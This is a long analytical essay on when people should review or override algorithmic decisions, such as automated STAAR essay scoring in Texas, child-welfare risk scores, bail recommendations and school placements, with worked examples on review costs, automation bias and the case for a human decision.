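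Baker's reasons are mostly practical. He spent several months building an on-screen character that responded when pupils exploited a program's hints to avoid learning, and it worked in only a few lessons. Automated responses can also fail in ways their designers did not expect. An encouraging message may annoy a pupil the twelfth time she sees it, and if she starts crying, the program is unlikely to detect it. Baker accepts that engineers could overcome these limits. Language models can now respond to much more than the programs of 2016 could, but they may not detect that a pupil is upset if she doesn't type anything about it.

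Teachers also differ in how well they use reports, so Baker proposes collecting their strategies, testing them and recommending the ones that work. He adds that a teacher who ignores a warning may have recognised a special case that the model cannot, and programmers could use such cases to improve the model. But she may instead have been too busy to act, so they would need to ask her why she ignored it.

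This arrangement suits teaching because a pupil loses little if she practises fractions for ten unnecessary minutes before her teacher reads the report. An exam board, however, has to issue a final grade. It can have people re-mark some of the answers, as Texas does with its state tests, but it needs a way to choose which answers to send them.

### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, base the choice on how much harm a decision could do. They argue that high average accuracy does not entitle an institution to assume that its algorithm suits a particular person. If the decision could seriously harm her, the institution should presume she is an exception and act against her only when it is confident she is not. This reverses Schauer's presumption, under which an official follows the rule unless there is a strong reason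 not to. For a decision that can do little harm, such as which fractions exercise a pupil gets next, they would accept a cursory check.

Before using an algorithm's result, the institution would have to consider the possible harm, how much of the relevant information about the person the algorithm uses, and how uncertain the result is. More information does not always make a result more certain. Suppose a program predicts how a new student will do by finding past students who resemble her. If it compares marks from every year of school and not just the last, it will find fewer matches to base its prediction on. Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect records, because a student's success at college also depends on later events, such as whether she gets tutoring or takes a part-time job.

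A person can claim this right without proving that the algorithm made a mistake. This is often impossible to prove, since a college that rejects an applicant never learns how she would have done there. Cen and Raghavan give the example of deciding by coin flip, which will be right about some people but which nobody should use for a serious decision. A careful institution can also respect the right and still make a mistake.

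They suggest settling disputes through a procedure modelled on American employment discrimination law. The student would have to show that the institution had neglected the harm, her circumstances or the uncertainty. The institution could reply that a different decision would have taken significant resources or done disproportionate harm to others. She could then propose an alternative that avoided both problems. The procedure would have helped England's students in 2020, who had no exam results to cite.

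Cen and Raghavan say that an institution should choose the less harmful option when it is too uncertain. This is good advice for a school deciding whether to expel a pupil, because the school can let her stay. It is less useful to a school with 30 tutoring places, because giving a place to one pupil as an exception takes it from another, who may be an exception too. That school needs to know in which cases a person could judge better than the program.

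### Students who look the same to a model

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose a way to find out. They look for groups of cases that no available model can tell apart, and then test whether an expert can. A group S counts as indistinguishable if every model f under consideration satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

X is the recorded data, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Within such a group, a model's predictions have almost no linear relationship with the outcomes. Nadia and Owen, who have the same six marks, would belong to the same group.

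The next step is to compare an expert's past predictions for the group with the outcomes. If they are related, the expert has noticed something that the models missed, and the program should use her predictions for that group. Suppose 100 students have identical records and half of them would cope with advanced maths. A model can do no better than give each a 50% chance, which produces a mean squared error of 0.25. Their teacher says which students will cope, and she is right about 70% of those who would and 70% of those who would not. If the program now gives a 70% chance to the students she picks and 30% to the others, the error falls to

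0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Alur and colleagues prove that, apart from a small allowance for α, the improvement is at least four times the square of the covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcomes. In this example the covariance is 0.1, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.04, which equals the fall from 0.25 to 0.21.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out that an expert can add information even if her own predictions are poor. Suppose a teacher predicts exam marks that are always 15 points too high. A program's predictions may be closer on average, but she may still know which of two students with the same record will do better. The program could subtract 15 from her predictions and use the results. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) applies the same idea to doctors, who may see differences between patients that an algorithm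 cannot distinguish from their records.

Alur and colleagues tested their method on 500 chest X-rays. They compared how well eight programs and three radiologists detected a partly or fully collapsed lung, treating the majority verdict of five other radiologists as correct. Overall, the programs and the radiologists did about equally well. But in 148 cases (29.6%), all eight programs reported a collapse, and the radiologists could identify some of the cases where there was none.

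The percentages in the study imply that 42 of these 148 patients had no collapse. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of them but missed 17 of the 106 real cases. If the hospital had replaced the programs' results with this radiologist's judgements, the number of errors would have fallen from 42 to 41. With another of the radiologists, it would have risen to 51. Alur and colleagues used a measure that gives no credit for reporting the same thing every time, so all three radiologists scored higher than the programs. This shows that the radiologists had useful information, but it only weakly supports giving them the final say. It may be better to use an expert's opinion as one input to a calculation, as in the example of the 100 students.

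A school would need many past predictions and outcomes to use this method. If it has never let students with an average of 62 into advanced maths, it cannot check whether its teachers can tell which of them would cope. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only how to predict one well-defined outcome in conditions that do not change. Teachers, as Biesta describes them, have to balance several purposes, which is a different problem.

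### When a review is worth making

A simple rule for routing is to send a case to a person if

m > h + c

Here m is the model's chance of being wrong about the case, h is the person's, and c is the staff time a review takes, converted into an equivalent number of errors. If a school would use up to 200 minutes of staff time to prevent one wrong mark, then for a ten-minute review c is 10/200, or 0.05.

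Suppose the program has a 30% chance of giving an essay the wrong mark and an examiner has a 10% chance. The essay should go to the examiner, because review would reduce the chance of a wrong mark by 20 percentage points. If another essay is so unusual that the program has a 40% chance of being wrong and the examiner 38%, review would reduce the chance by only 2 points. That is not worth the cost, even though the program's mark is very doubtful.

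Reviewers usually see the program's mark and decide whether to change it, so they can correct wrong marks but also spoil right ones. Suppose a program gives 1,000 marks, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong marks she sees and spoils 5% of the right ones. With these invented figures, whether her review leaves fewer wrong marks or more depends on which marks she reviews.

| Marks reviewed | Wrong marks among them | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong marks at the end |
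|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 30 | about 48 | about 68 |
| The 100 least certain, if the program tends to be uncertain when it is wrong | 35 | 21 | about 3 | about 32 |
| The 100 least certain, if its uncertainty is no guide to its errors | 5 | 3 | about 5 | about 52 |

Reviewing everything does harm because there are 19 right marks for every wrong one, so even a low rate of spoiling adds up. To find the break-even point, let p be the share of reviewed marks that are wrong, r the share of wrong marks the reviewer corrects and s the share of right marks she spoils. Reviewing reduces the number of errors if

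rp > s(1 − p)

or, rearranged,

p > s / (r + s)

With the reviewer's figures, this is 0.05/0.65, or 7.7%, so more than one in 13 of the marks she sees must be wrong for her review to reduce the number of errors. If each review has a cost of c, the condition becomes p > (s + c)/(r + s). With c at 0.05, the break-even share doubles to 15.4%. This condition is the routing rule with m equal to p and h equal to (1 − r)p + s(1 − p), the chance that a mark is wrong after her review.

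How much evidence the reviewer requires matters as much as which cases she reviews. If she changed a mark only when the evidence was almost as decisive as a broken leg, she might correct just 40% of the wrong marks but spoil only 1% of the right ones. Ignoring costs, the break-even share of wrong marks would fall to 2.4%. She could then review all 1,000 marks, correcting 20 and spoiling about ten.

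Cen and Raghavan argue that the possible harm also matters. Suppose a university reviews only fails, and considers wrongly failing a student five times as bad as wrongly passing one. With the original reviewer, the condition becomes 5 × 0.6p > 0.05(1 − p). Ignoring costs, review is then worthwhile if more than 1.6% of the fails are wrong.

### Confident and wrong

The rule depends on knowing how likely the program is to be wrong about each student. The program's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer, can be misleading because it comes from the same assumptions as the answer. If an assumption is false for a student, the program may give a wrong answer with high confidence.

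Bayesian knowledge tracing shows how this can happen. The student who knows how to add fractions but slips on 40% of questions will get her first two wrong 16% of the time. The program assumes a slip rate of 10%, so it gives two slips in a row a probability of only 1%. With the same starting numbers as before, it then puts the chance that she knows the skill at 12%. If the school asks teachers to review only the students whose estimates are close to 50%, nobody will look at her case.

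A program's high-confidence predictions can also be wrong when its probabilities are accurate. Suppose 1,000 students have the same low marks, and 20 of them would cope with advanced maths because a family crisis had lowered their marks. The program gives each student a 98% chance of not coping, which is the correct figure for the group. If people review only the uncertain cases, they will miss all 20.

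Cen and Raghavan list four reasons why a model may not fit someone, and each affects the model's confidence differently. If the training data contained few students like her, some models can report more uncertainty. If the model is too simple, for example because it fits a straight line to a curved relationship, it may give no sign of where it fits badly. If conditions have changed since its training, its confidence reflects the old conditions. If an important fact is missing from the records, as with Nadia, her data look the same as those of students for whom the model's predictions are correct.

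Kizilcec and Lee describe another way this can happen, in college admissions. The features of an application essay may predict success differently depending on the applicant's native language. A model that has learned one relationship, mostly from native speakers, will apply it to everyone else with the same confidence. Ofqual had a similar problem in 2020, when its search for atypical students relied on data it already held.

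### Finding the errors a program is confident about

One remedy is to check some confident results at random. In the example above, the reviewer sees the 100 least certain marks and leaves 900. If the program's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors, 15 of the 900 are wrong, but if it is no guide, 45 are. A random sample of 200 of those 900 would contain about three wrong marks in the first case and ten in the second, so the school could use it to detect that its routing was not working.

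The school would need a more reliable check than an ordinary review to tell the two cases apart. The original reviewer would change similar numbers of marks in both, about 12 in the better case and 16 in the worse one, because most of her changes would be to marks that were already right. The school could have two examiners mark the sample without seeing the program's marks, and then settle any disagreements.

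Random checks also often miss rare problems. If a fault affects one student in 1,000, a sample of 200 has only about an 18% chance of including anyone affected. A school could check more students from groups the program is likely to misjudge, such as disabled students or recent arrivals, but it would have to know which groups those are.

For placements, re-reading the file may not be enough, because the school has no record of how rejected students would have done. To find out, it would have to admit a few randomly chosen students from just below the cutoff, and support any who struggled.

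Requests for review from students and teachers can reveal facts that no sample of the school's records would contain. Many requests will be mistaken, but with the original reviewer, and ignoring costs, reviewing them reduces errors as long as more than one in 13 concerns a wrong result. Reviews would still reduce errors if nine out of ten students who asked for one already had the right mark.

However, relying on requests favours students with confident parents, and a student whose result is too high has no reason to make one. A pupil who gets extra fractions exercises may not realise that the program has misjudged her. A school could reduce this unfairness by asking every student whether anything had affected their work that teachers might not know about. Some students would still not mention their troubles, but nobody would need to know the appeals procedure or have a parent willing to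 complain.

A school can also run a second program and review the marks on which the two disagree. Suppose the second program also gets 50 of the 1,000 marks wrong. If its errors are unrelated to the first program's, the two will disagree on about 95 marks. These will include nearly all the first program's errors, which will make up roughly half of the 95, well above the break-even share. But if the programs share 40 of their 50 errors and give the same wrong marks, they will disagree on only 20 marks, and the reviewer will never see the 40 shared errors.

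The X-ray study suggests this is a serious risk. All eight programs agreed on the 148 cases but were wrong about 42 of them. A rule that sent a radiologist only the cases where the programs disagreed would have sent none of these. Alur and colleagues argue that a human opinion may be especially valuable where models agree, since they may all be making the same mistake. The same may be true of the essay-marking models in OpRaise's study.

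A second opinion is more useful if it relies on different evidence. Two programs that read the same exam script may both underrate a chemistry student who panics in exams. A ten-minute conversation with a teacher who has not seen the mark could show that the student knows more than she wrote.

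## Whether overrides correct more outcomes than they spoil

Texas is a good place to look for evidence about overrides because people there re-mark thousands of students' written answers every year. Students in the state sit the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), and since December 2023 a program has scored most of their written answers. In spring 2026 schools asked people to rescore 64,489 reading tests, and more than 13,300 scores went up, according to the San Antonio television station KSAT. These increases are weak evidence that people mark better than the program, partly because people had given many of the original scores.

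### How Texas divides the scoring

Texas law limits multiple-choice questions to 75% of the points on a test and gives the state 21 days to report results. Students gave about 15.8 million written answers on the 2024 tests, according to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), a ruling in a lawsuit over school ratings. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, estimated that having people score everything would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

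The program imitates human scorers because its designers fitted it to answers that people had already scored, using features such as spelling, grammar and sentence variety, and others related to meaning. After the program scores the answers, the Texas Education Agency sends some of them to people. The agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that 28.2% of 9.7 million answers on the reading tests went to people.

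| Why a person scored the answer | Answers | Share of answers sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| The program was unsure of its score | 1,588,547 | 58% |
| Random check | 926,506 | 34% |
| The answer looked unusual, for example because of its vocabulary | 222,471 | 8% |

When a person scores an answer, they do not see the program's score, and theirs becomes final. The agency found that the program performed poorly on answers it scored with low confidence. This supports the routing, because low confidence is some guide to the program's errors. The random check also lets the agency look for errors in scores given with high confidence.

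Some answers get a zero without a person seeing them. In 2024 the program gave zero to 9.6% of third-graders' essays because they had eight words or fewer, and to another 5.4% because they mostly copied the passage or the question. Most of these zeros are probably right. But the word limit rests on the assumption that a child who typed so few words had little to say, which is false for a child who types very slowly. Texas allows an adult to type for students who need it, so a slow typist's score may depend on whether her school arranged this.

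### Corrections to people's scores

Requests for rescoring have risen quickly. KSAT reports the number of requests each year, and the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports the number of changed scores for 2025, when the agency was still working through the requests.

| Spring | Requests | Scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | – |
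| 2025 | 21,620 | nearly 6,200 |
| 2026 | 64,489 | more than 13,300 |

For the second year, more than a third of the Dallas district's requests succeeded, and its superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, saw a pattern. In 2026 the scoring program gave only 58% of the scores that were later raised, and people gave the other 42%, although many districts blamed the program.

People gave about a quarter of all first scores, so 42% is a large share. Per answer, a score from a person was about twice as likely to go up as one from the program:

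(0.42 / 0.25) / (0.58 / 0.75) ≈ 2.2

People get the harder answers, so it would also be hasty to conclude that they mark worse. Suppose the program scores 750 of 1,000 answers and people score the other 250. Of those 250, 85 are ordinary answers from the random check, and 165 are answers the program was unsure about or found unusual. Suppose also that a second marker raises 1% of ordinary answers and 2.8% of the hard ones, regardless of who scored them first. The second marker would then raise 7.5 of the program's scores and about 5.5 of the people's (0.85 + 4.62). People would account for 42% of the increases, the same share as in Texas, even though the program and the people mark equally well in this example.

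The requests are also a poor sample. District staff choose which tests to send, and an agency official told one superintendent that staff usually pick tests whose scores have a reasonable chance of going up. If they choose essays whose scores seem arguable, they will tend to choose ones that people scored because the program had low confidence in its score.

Rachel White, a professor of education policy at the University of Texas at Austin, took the tripling of requests in 2026 as a sign that teachers increasingly disagree with the scores. The director of the state's school accountability centre attributed the rise to publicity instead, and some districts said that free rescoring for certain students had left them money to submit more requests. If all 13,300 increases came from requests, about 21% of requests succeeded, compared with 28% the year before. The rate would be lower if the 13,300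 includes increases from free rescores. We should expect the rate to fall if districts first submitted the scores they doubted most and then moved on to weaker cases.

The random check allows a fairer comparison. It gives the agency two human scores for each essay as well as the program's, so the agency can check whether the program agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. According to the agency's 2024 report, every question met its standards on this sample. This is better evidence than the rescoring requests, although it comes from the agency and its contractor. But the check measures only agreement, so if human scorers undervalue short, plain essays, a program that closely matches their scores will undervalue them too and still pass.

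### A score that can only rise

The Texas Education Agency does not allow a review to lower a score, the Longview News-Journal reported. The agency's instructions are consistent with this but do not state it. Its *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) waives the review fee if a score "changes", while the current instructions in the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events* charge the district $50 unless the score improves.

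This rule affects how we should read the results. Suppose two equally good markers each give an essay the score it deserves 70% of the time, one point too low 15% of the time and one point too high 15% of the time. If their errors are independent, the second marker's score will be higher than the first's in about 23% of cases. The rule turns all of these into raised scores:

- In 10.5% of cases, a score that was too low becomes right.
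- In 10.5% of cases, a score that was right becomes too high.
- In about 2% of cases, a score that was too low becomes too high.

The second marker has spoiled as many scores as she corrected, and the wrong scores are now too high instead of too low, as under the Dutch rule for secondary school places. Real requests are not random, so the example does not explain the Texas figures, but it shows that a success rate of 20% or 30% does not prove that the first scores were worse than the second.

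The court made a similar point when it ruled for the state in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring could show whether the program and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. But the ruling is limited evidence of how well the program worked, because only the state called testing experts. They included Andrew Ho of Harvard, who testified that the program did better than a second human marker would have. The districts called administrators who found the results puzzling, and the court held that such doubts could not outweigh expert evidence.

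In 2025, Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring and 85% received higher scores, a result that is harder to attribute to chance. Across Texas, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted went up. In the example above, a second marker would raise 85% of scores only if every first score had been too low. Dallas's selection of tests does not seem to explain the increase by itself, because Dallas chose all the tests it submitted and only 35% of them went up. Something had probably gone wrong with third-grade scoring.

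Nearly 40% of those Dallas third-graders gained four points or more on a ten-point scale. The scoring rules may explain why the jumps were so large. Under the rules the agency described in 2024, a marker gives an essay up to three points for ideas and two for language, and both count twice in the final score. An essay that gets zero for ideas must also get zero for language. If a second marker gives a child's essay one point for ideas instead of none, the final score rises by two for ideas and can rise by up to four more for language, so this one disagreement can move the child from 0 to 6. The agency could make such errors less damaging by scoring language separately, which would help every child, not only those whose districts ask for a second marking.

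### Which students get a second score

A corrected score can matter a great deal to a student. Texas requires extra instruction for anyone who fails a STAAR test, and high school students must generally pass five of them to graduate, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas had 59 tests rescored in 2025. Twenty-two scores went up, moving seven students from failing to passing. One could stay in a basketball class, and another had room for an extra AP course.

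Those students depended on their district's willingness to pay. The school's principal, Ben Jones, thought few of its parents, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 on having a test rescored. In 2026 Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests, and 34% of the scores went up. The other 3,400 or so would have cost the district around $168,000, or nearly $100 for each score raised. North East, a district in San Antonio, looked at some of its students' scores but submitted none because it expected no benefit to scores or school ratings. More than 250 districts and charter networks made requests, out of roughly 1,200 districts in the state, so most students were in districts that requested rescoring for only some students or for none.

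Some districts also spend much less per changed score than others. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) collected figures from districts around San Antonio. Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City submitted 452 reading tests from grades 3 to 8, and 133 scores changed, at a cost of about $120 per change. It also submitted 145 high school English tests, and 11 scores changed, at about $600 per change. A district that wanted the most changes for its budget would concentrate on younger pupils, although the high school tests can decide whether a student graduates.

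School ratings give districts another reason to be selective about which tests they submit for rescoring. Texas grades its schools from A to F, largely by how many students reach certain levels on the tests, so a rescore that lifts a student over a threshold helps the school's rating. If a school does badly for several years, the state can take control from its elected school board. Northside, another San Antonio district, used statistical modelling to choose which schools' tests to submit. It submitted 60 tests from one school, and three students reached a higher level.

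Since December 2025 the Texas Education Agency has removed some of this inequality by automatically rescoring essays, at no charge, when a student is within one point of the next level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). These students no longer need a district with money or an attentive teacher to get a rescore. A state law will require automatic rescoring when a new test replaces STAAR in 2027–28, according to the agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). One district responded to the change by submitting essays from students who were two points away.

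The rule works less well for an atypical student. Suppose students need 25 points to pass, and two students each deserve 27. The marker takes three points too many off the first student's essay, and she gets 24. The second student writes in an unusual style, loses six points too many, and gets 21. The agency automatically rescores the first essay but not the second, although the marking error on the second was larger. The second student's district may also decide that a rescore isn't worth $50. A third student who deserves 23 but got 25 will pass, and no one will check her score.

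A review that doesn't wait for requests can reach far more students. In 2026 the agency's experts rechecked short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase, on more than 1.6 million tests. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that about 1.7% of the scores went up. That is around 27,000 scores, roughly twice the number that rose on the reading tests. The program that scores longer answers had not marked any of these short answers. One middle school in Galveston went from a D to a score of 75. Short answers are easier to review in bulk because experts who accept one spelling or phrase can accept it for everyone. Essays have to be read individually, and rereading them all would cost more than the state has been willing to pay.

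Timing also affects who benefits. Arlington asked for rescores in June 2025, but a problem at the agency kept the new results out of that year's school ratings, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. A student who learns in August that she passed in April may already be scheduled for remedial English.

### Child-welfare staff who noticed wrong scores

A person who rescores an essay in Texas reads the same words as the first marker. The case for overrides is stronger when the person knows something the program does not, as Nadia's teacher did. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone calls the county to report that a child may be in danger, staff decide whether to investigate. Since 2016 a program has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family.

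For a time, a technical fault caused the program to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, works out the score that staff should have seen in each case and compares it with the one they saw. Staff were paying attention to the program, since their decisions moved closer to its scores after it arrived. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

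Nobody told staff which scores were wrong, so this is good evidence against Green's claim that officials usually cannot spot an algorithm's errors. But the staff had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's records, which gave them much more to go on than a person who can see only the score and the program's own data. A score was "wrong" if it differed from the one the program would normally have given, and the normal score could also misjudge a child. The staff caught faults in the arithmetic, which may be easier than catching a false assumption that affects every score.

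Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues studied four years of decisions in the same county for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They estimated that if staff had always followed the program, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for reported Black children than for reported white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for things the program handled badly.

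A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions. Investigating fewer Black families is an improvement if the program had overstated their risk, but it endangers children if the program had not. Cheng and colleagues' findings were less clear on accuracy than on the gap, partly because the county rarely learns what happened in a home it chose not to investigate.

### Judges who depart from a recommendation

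American judges face a similar choice when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In many courts a program recommends release or detention, and the judge may disagree. It is hard to tell which was right, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Schools likewise cannot observe how students kept out of advanced maths would have done in it.

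In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated whether a judge's overrides led to better results than the algorithm would have produced. The court they studied assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Cases from judges who released more people therefore helped to show how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

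For 90% of the judges, overrides did not correct more outcomes than they spoiled. Most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random choices. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and her colleagues found signs that the better judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. The others were more likely to overreact to striking events in a defendant's history.

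The result counts against giving everyone the final say, at least in that court. It also shows that some people can override well even when most overrides are poor. A school that banned overrides because most were poor would also lose the good ones. It would do better to find out whose overrides work, but that takes a lot of data. A school would need to know the outcomes of about 50 of a teacher's overrides to tell whether she is right 70% of the time or only guessing. Few teachers make that many in several years, so a school would usually have to judge a whole department, or one type of override, instead of one teacher.

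People can also override an algorithm more often for some groups than for others. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) examined Kentucky after a 2011 law required judges to consult a risk score and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could still require money bail, and they did so more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendation more often than judges in racially mixed counties. Racial gaps in bail grew as a result, although the recommendation was the same for everyone at the same risk level.

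Discretion reduced a racial gap in Pittsburgh and increased one in Kentucky. The two programs made different errors and the staff had different information, so neither result reliably predicts what would happen in a school. Both are good reasons to count overrides by group. A head teacher who checked only the program's placements would miss unfairness like Kentucky's, which came from the overrides.

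### Seeing the machine's answer first

People who review a program's results may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having reason to doubt it. A teacher might read a brilliant essay, see that a program gave it 62, and decide that she had been too generous. She might also fail to follow up with a student who has stopped handing in work because a program that predicts dropouts flagged nobody in her class.

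In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch, Xue Chen and colleagues tested whether radiologists catch an AI system's mistakes. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 breast X-rays into the standard categories for suspected cancer. Beside each image they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of the radiologists' answers were right, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time, those with moderate experience 25%, and the most experienced 45%.

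Experience helped, but the most experienced doctors still followed bad advice in many cases, even though they had the image in front of them and could read it without the machine. The study may overstate the problem in ordinary work, because no patient could be harmed in the experiment and some of the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read.

Seeing a program's mark first can raise an examiner's average accuracy while making her less accurate for the students who most need her. Suppose an examiner working alone marks 70% of essays correctly. When she sees the program's mark first, she correctly marks 80% of the essays the program gets right and 25% of those it gets wrong. If the program is right about 90% of essays, her overall accuracy rises to 74.5%, but her accuracy for students whom the program misjudges falls from 70% to 25%. The university's overall figures would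 improve, so it could easily miss that students with unusual essays had lost most of the protection a human marker was supposed to give them.

The essay-marking studies give little evidence of how strong this effect is among teachers, because the human markers in both worked without seeing the AI's marks and so had no chance to change their minds. *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a study in which researchers had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays that people had already marked. ChatGPT gave weak essays higher marks than people had and strong essays lower ones, and in one case the marks differed by 40 out of 100. OpRaise found the same movement toward the middle with newer models.

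A university could measure this with its own examiners. It would give the same essays to two randomly chosen groups and show one of them an AI mark first, including a few marks that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The size of the pull is

pull = (mark after seeing the AI's − mark without it) / (AI's mark − mark without it)

Suppose examiners would give an essay 75 on average, the AI gives it 65, and examiners who see that mark give it 71. Seeing the AI's mark has closed 4 points of the 10-point gap, so the pull is 0.4. Some pull is reasonable, since a second opinion can correct a careless mark. But an examiner who uses the AI well should move less when its mark is wrong. If the pull is as strong on the planted errors as on other marks, she is deferring to the AI without checking it, and her marks will drift toward the middle, as the AI's do.

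Texas avoids the problem by hiding the program's score from the people who score the same answers, but they then have to do the whole job themselves. A university that adopted AI to save its examiners time would save little if they still had to mark every essay before seeing the AI's mark. It could instead ask for blind marks only on the essays it routes to people and on a random sample of the rest.

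### What useful overrides have in common

Extra information is the best-supported explanation for why some people improve on an algorithm. It is consistent with the findings on the Allegheny staff who resisted wrong scores, the minority of judges who did better than the algorithm, and the radiologists in the X-ray study by Alur and colleagues, who saw signs that eight programs had missed. None of these studies randomly assigned who received the information, so other differences between skilled and unskilled people may explain part of the result. The information also has to be relevant, since the weaker judges had plenty of facts about the defendant but put too much weight on the dramatic ones.

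The case for feedback is mostly indirect. Kahneman and Klein's account predicts poor intuition where people rarely learn that they were wrong, as in bail decisions. But the judges who did well had no obvious advantage in feedback over those who did badly, so feedback cannot be the whole explanation. Schools can easily supply some feedback. For example, if a teacher moves a student up against the program's advice, the school can tell her a term later how the student is doing.

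A teacher needs time, since with one minute per student she cannot read an essay or ask a question. None of the court, child-welfare or radiology studies compared people who had more time with people who had less, so they don't show how much she needs. More time may not help someone who has only the program's data, because she would be reading the same file more slowly and might talk herself into an exception.

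An experiment in aviation psychology gives some support for having people write down their reasons. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students carry out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors through relying on the aid. Marking essays is a different task, though, and being accountable for accuracy is more demanding than filling in a box. Written reasons are more certain to be useful afterwards, because a school that knows a teacher made an exception because "he seemed capable" can ask what she saw and check whether she has been equally ready to see it in other students. The school should also ask for a reason when she follows the program in a doubtful case, since otherwise a busy teacher could avoid writing one by accepting the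 program's result.

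## Whether students are owed a human decision

Suppose a school uses a program to place pupils in maths classes, and its teachers would do the job equally well and misplace the same pupils. A pupil then finds out that no person considered her case. Does she have a complaint?

This test is fair only if the two methods misplace the same students. If they made the same number of errors but the program's errors fell mainly on atypical students, those students could object to the errors themselves. If the results are identical, students can object only that the procedure itself wronged them.

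### Someone to answer for the result

If a teacher decides a pupil's placement, the pupil can ask her why, tell her something she did not know, and complain to the head teacher if the answer is poor. A program can generate reasons, but nobody can hold it responsible for them. Geddes adds that when officials rely on predictions based on other people's behaviour, the person being judged loses her role in establishing the facts about herself.

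In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that people are easier to understand than machines. Nobody can see into another person's mind, and the reasons people give are not always sincere. A program can be easier to test. For example, a school that suspects surnames affect placements can change a pupil's surname and rerun the program, but it cannot make a teacher forget the name she has read.

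Such a test can show which facts changed a result, but someone still has to defend using those facts. That person need not have made the decision. The head teacher who chose the program could explain it, listen to the pupil and move her to another class. Answerability therefore supports a right to have a person hear a complaint more than a right to have a person make the original decision. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to rules for the system as a whole. As with overrides, whoever hears the challenge would need the time and authority to change the result.

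### A judge who could be in the student's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that the people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror could one day be a defendant, so a community that uses juries is in a sense ruling itself. A computer could never be in the defendant's position, and the paper suggests that courts will be ready for robot judges when robots are also defendants.

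In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that this is a reason to keep some judgements human even if machines produce better results in every way. They also argue that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

The role-reversal argument fits schools imperfectly. A teacher was once a student and may remember how a bad mark felt, but her pupils will never mark her work. The argument fits a university misconduct panel with student members better, because any of them could face the same panel next year. But if role reversal is valuable only because people judge more carefully when they could be in the other person's place, a program that produced equally careful judgments would do as well. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson therefore need the stronger claim that a person's equals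 should judge her whatever the effect on the verdict.

Huq objects that mercy is a poor basis for a right, since officials grant it at their discretion and nobody is entitled to it. But a student facing expulsion could have a right to a decision-maker who is able to show mercy, even if the student has no right to mercy itself, just as a defendant has a right to a fair trial but not to an acquittal. This argument is weaker for exam grades, since other people rely on them.

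### Being read by a teacher

Another argument is that having a teacher read your work is part of your education. OpRaise held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students, who saw marking as part of a "social contract" between students and academics. A student at Manchester Metropolitan worried that someone who had worked hard on an essay and got terrible feedback from AI might feel that nobody "of importance" had received it. A Cambridge student said that talking to a lecturer about your work "almost inspires you to try better". Marking also helps academics see what students are thinking and plan their teaching.

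The quality of the feedback does not explain these reactions. Participants in OpRaise found it hard to tell human comments from AI comments of the same length. Suppose a university secretly replaced its teachers' comments with equally good ones from a program. Students would get the same help with their writing, but they could complain that they had been led to believe a teacher had read it, and making the program more accurate would not resolve that complaint.

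Eleven students are too few to show how common this feeling is. The argument also depends on who does the reading. An examiner who marks anonymous scripts for a national exam never meets the students, so the students lose little of this relationship if a program marks their scripts instead. A university could also let a program decide the mark and still give the student a human reader, by having a teacher read the essay and discuss it with her.

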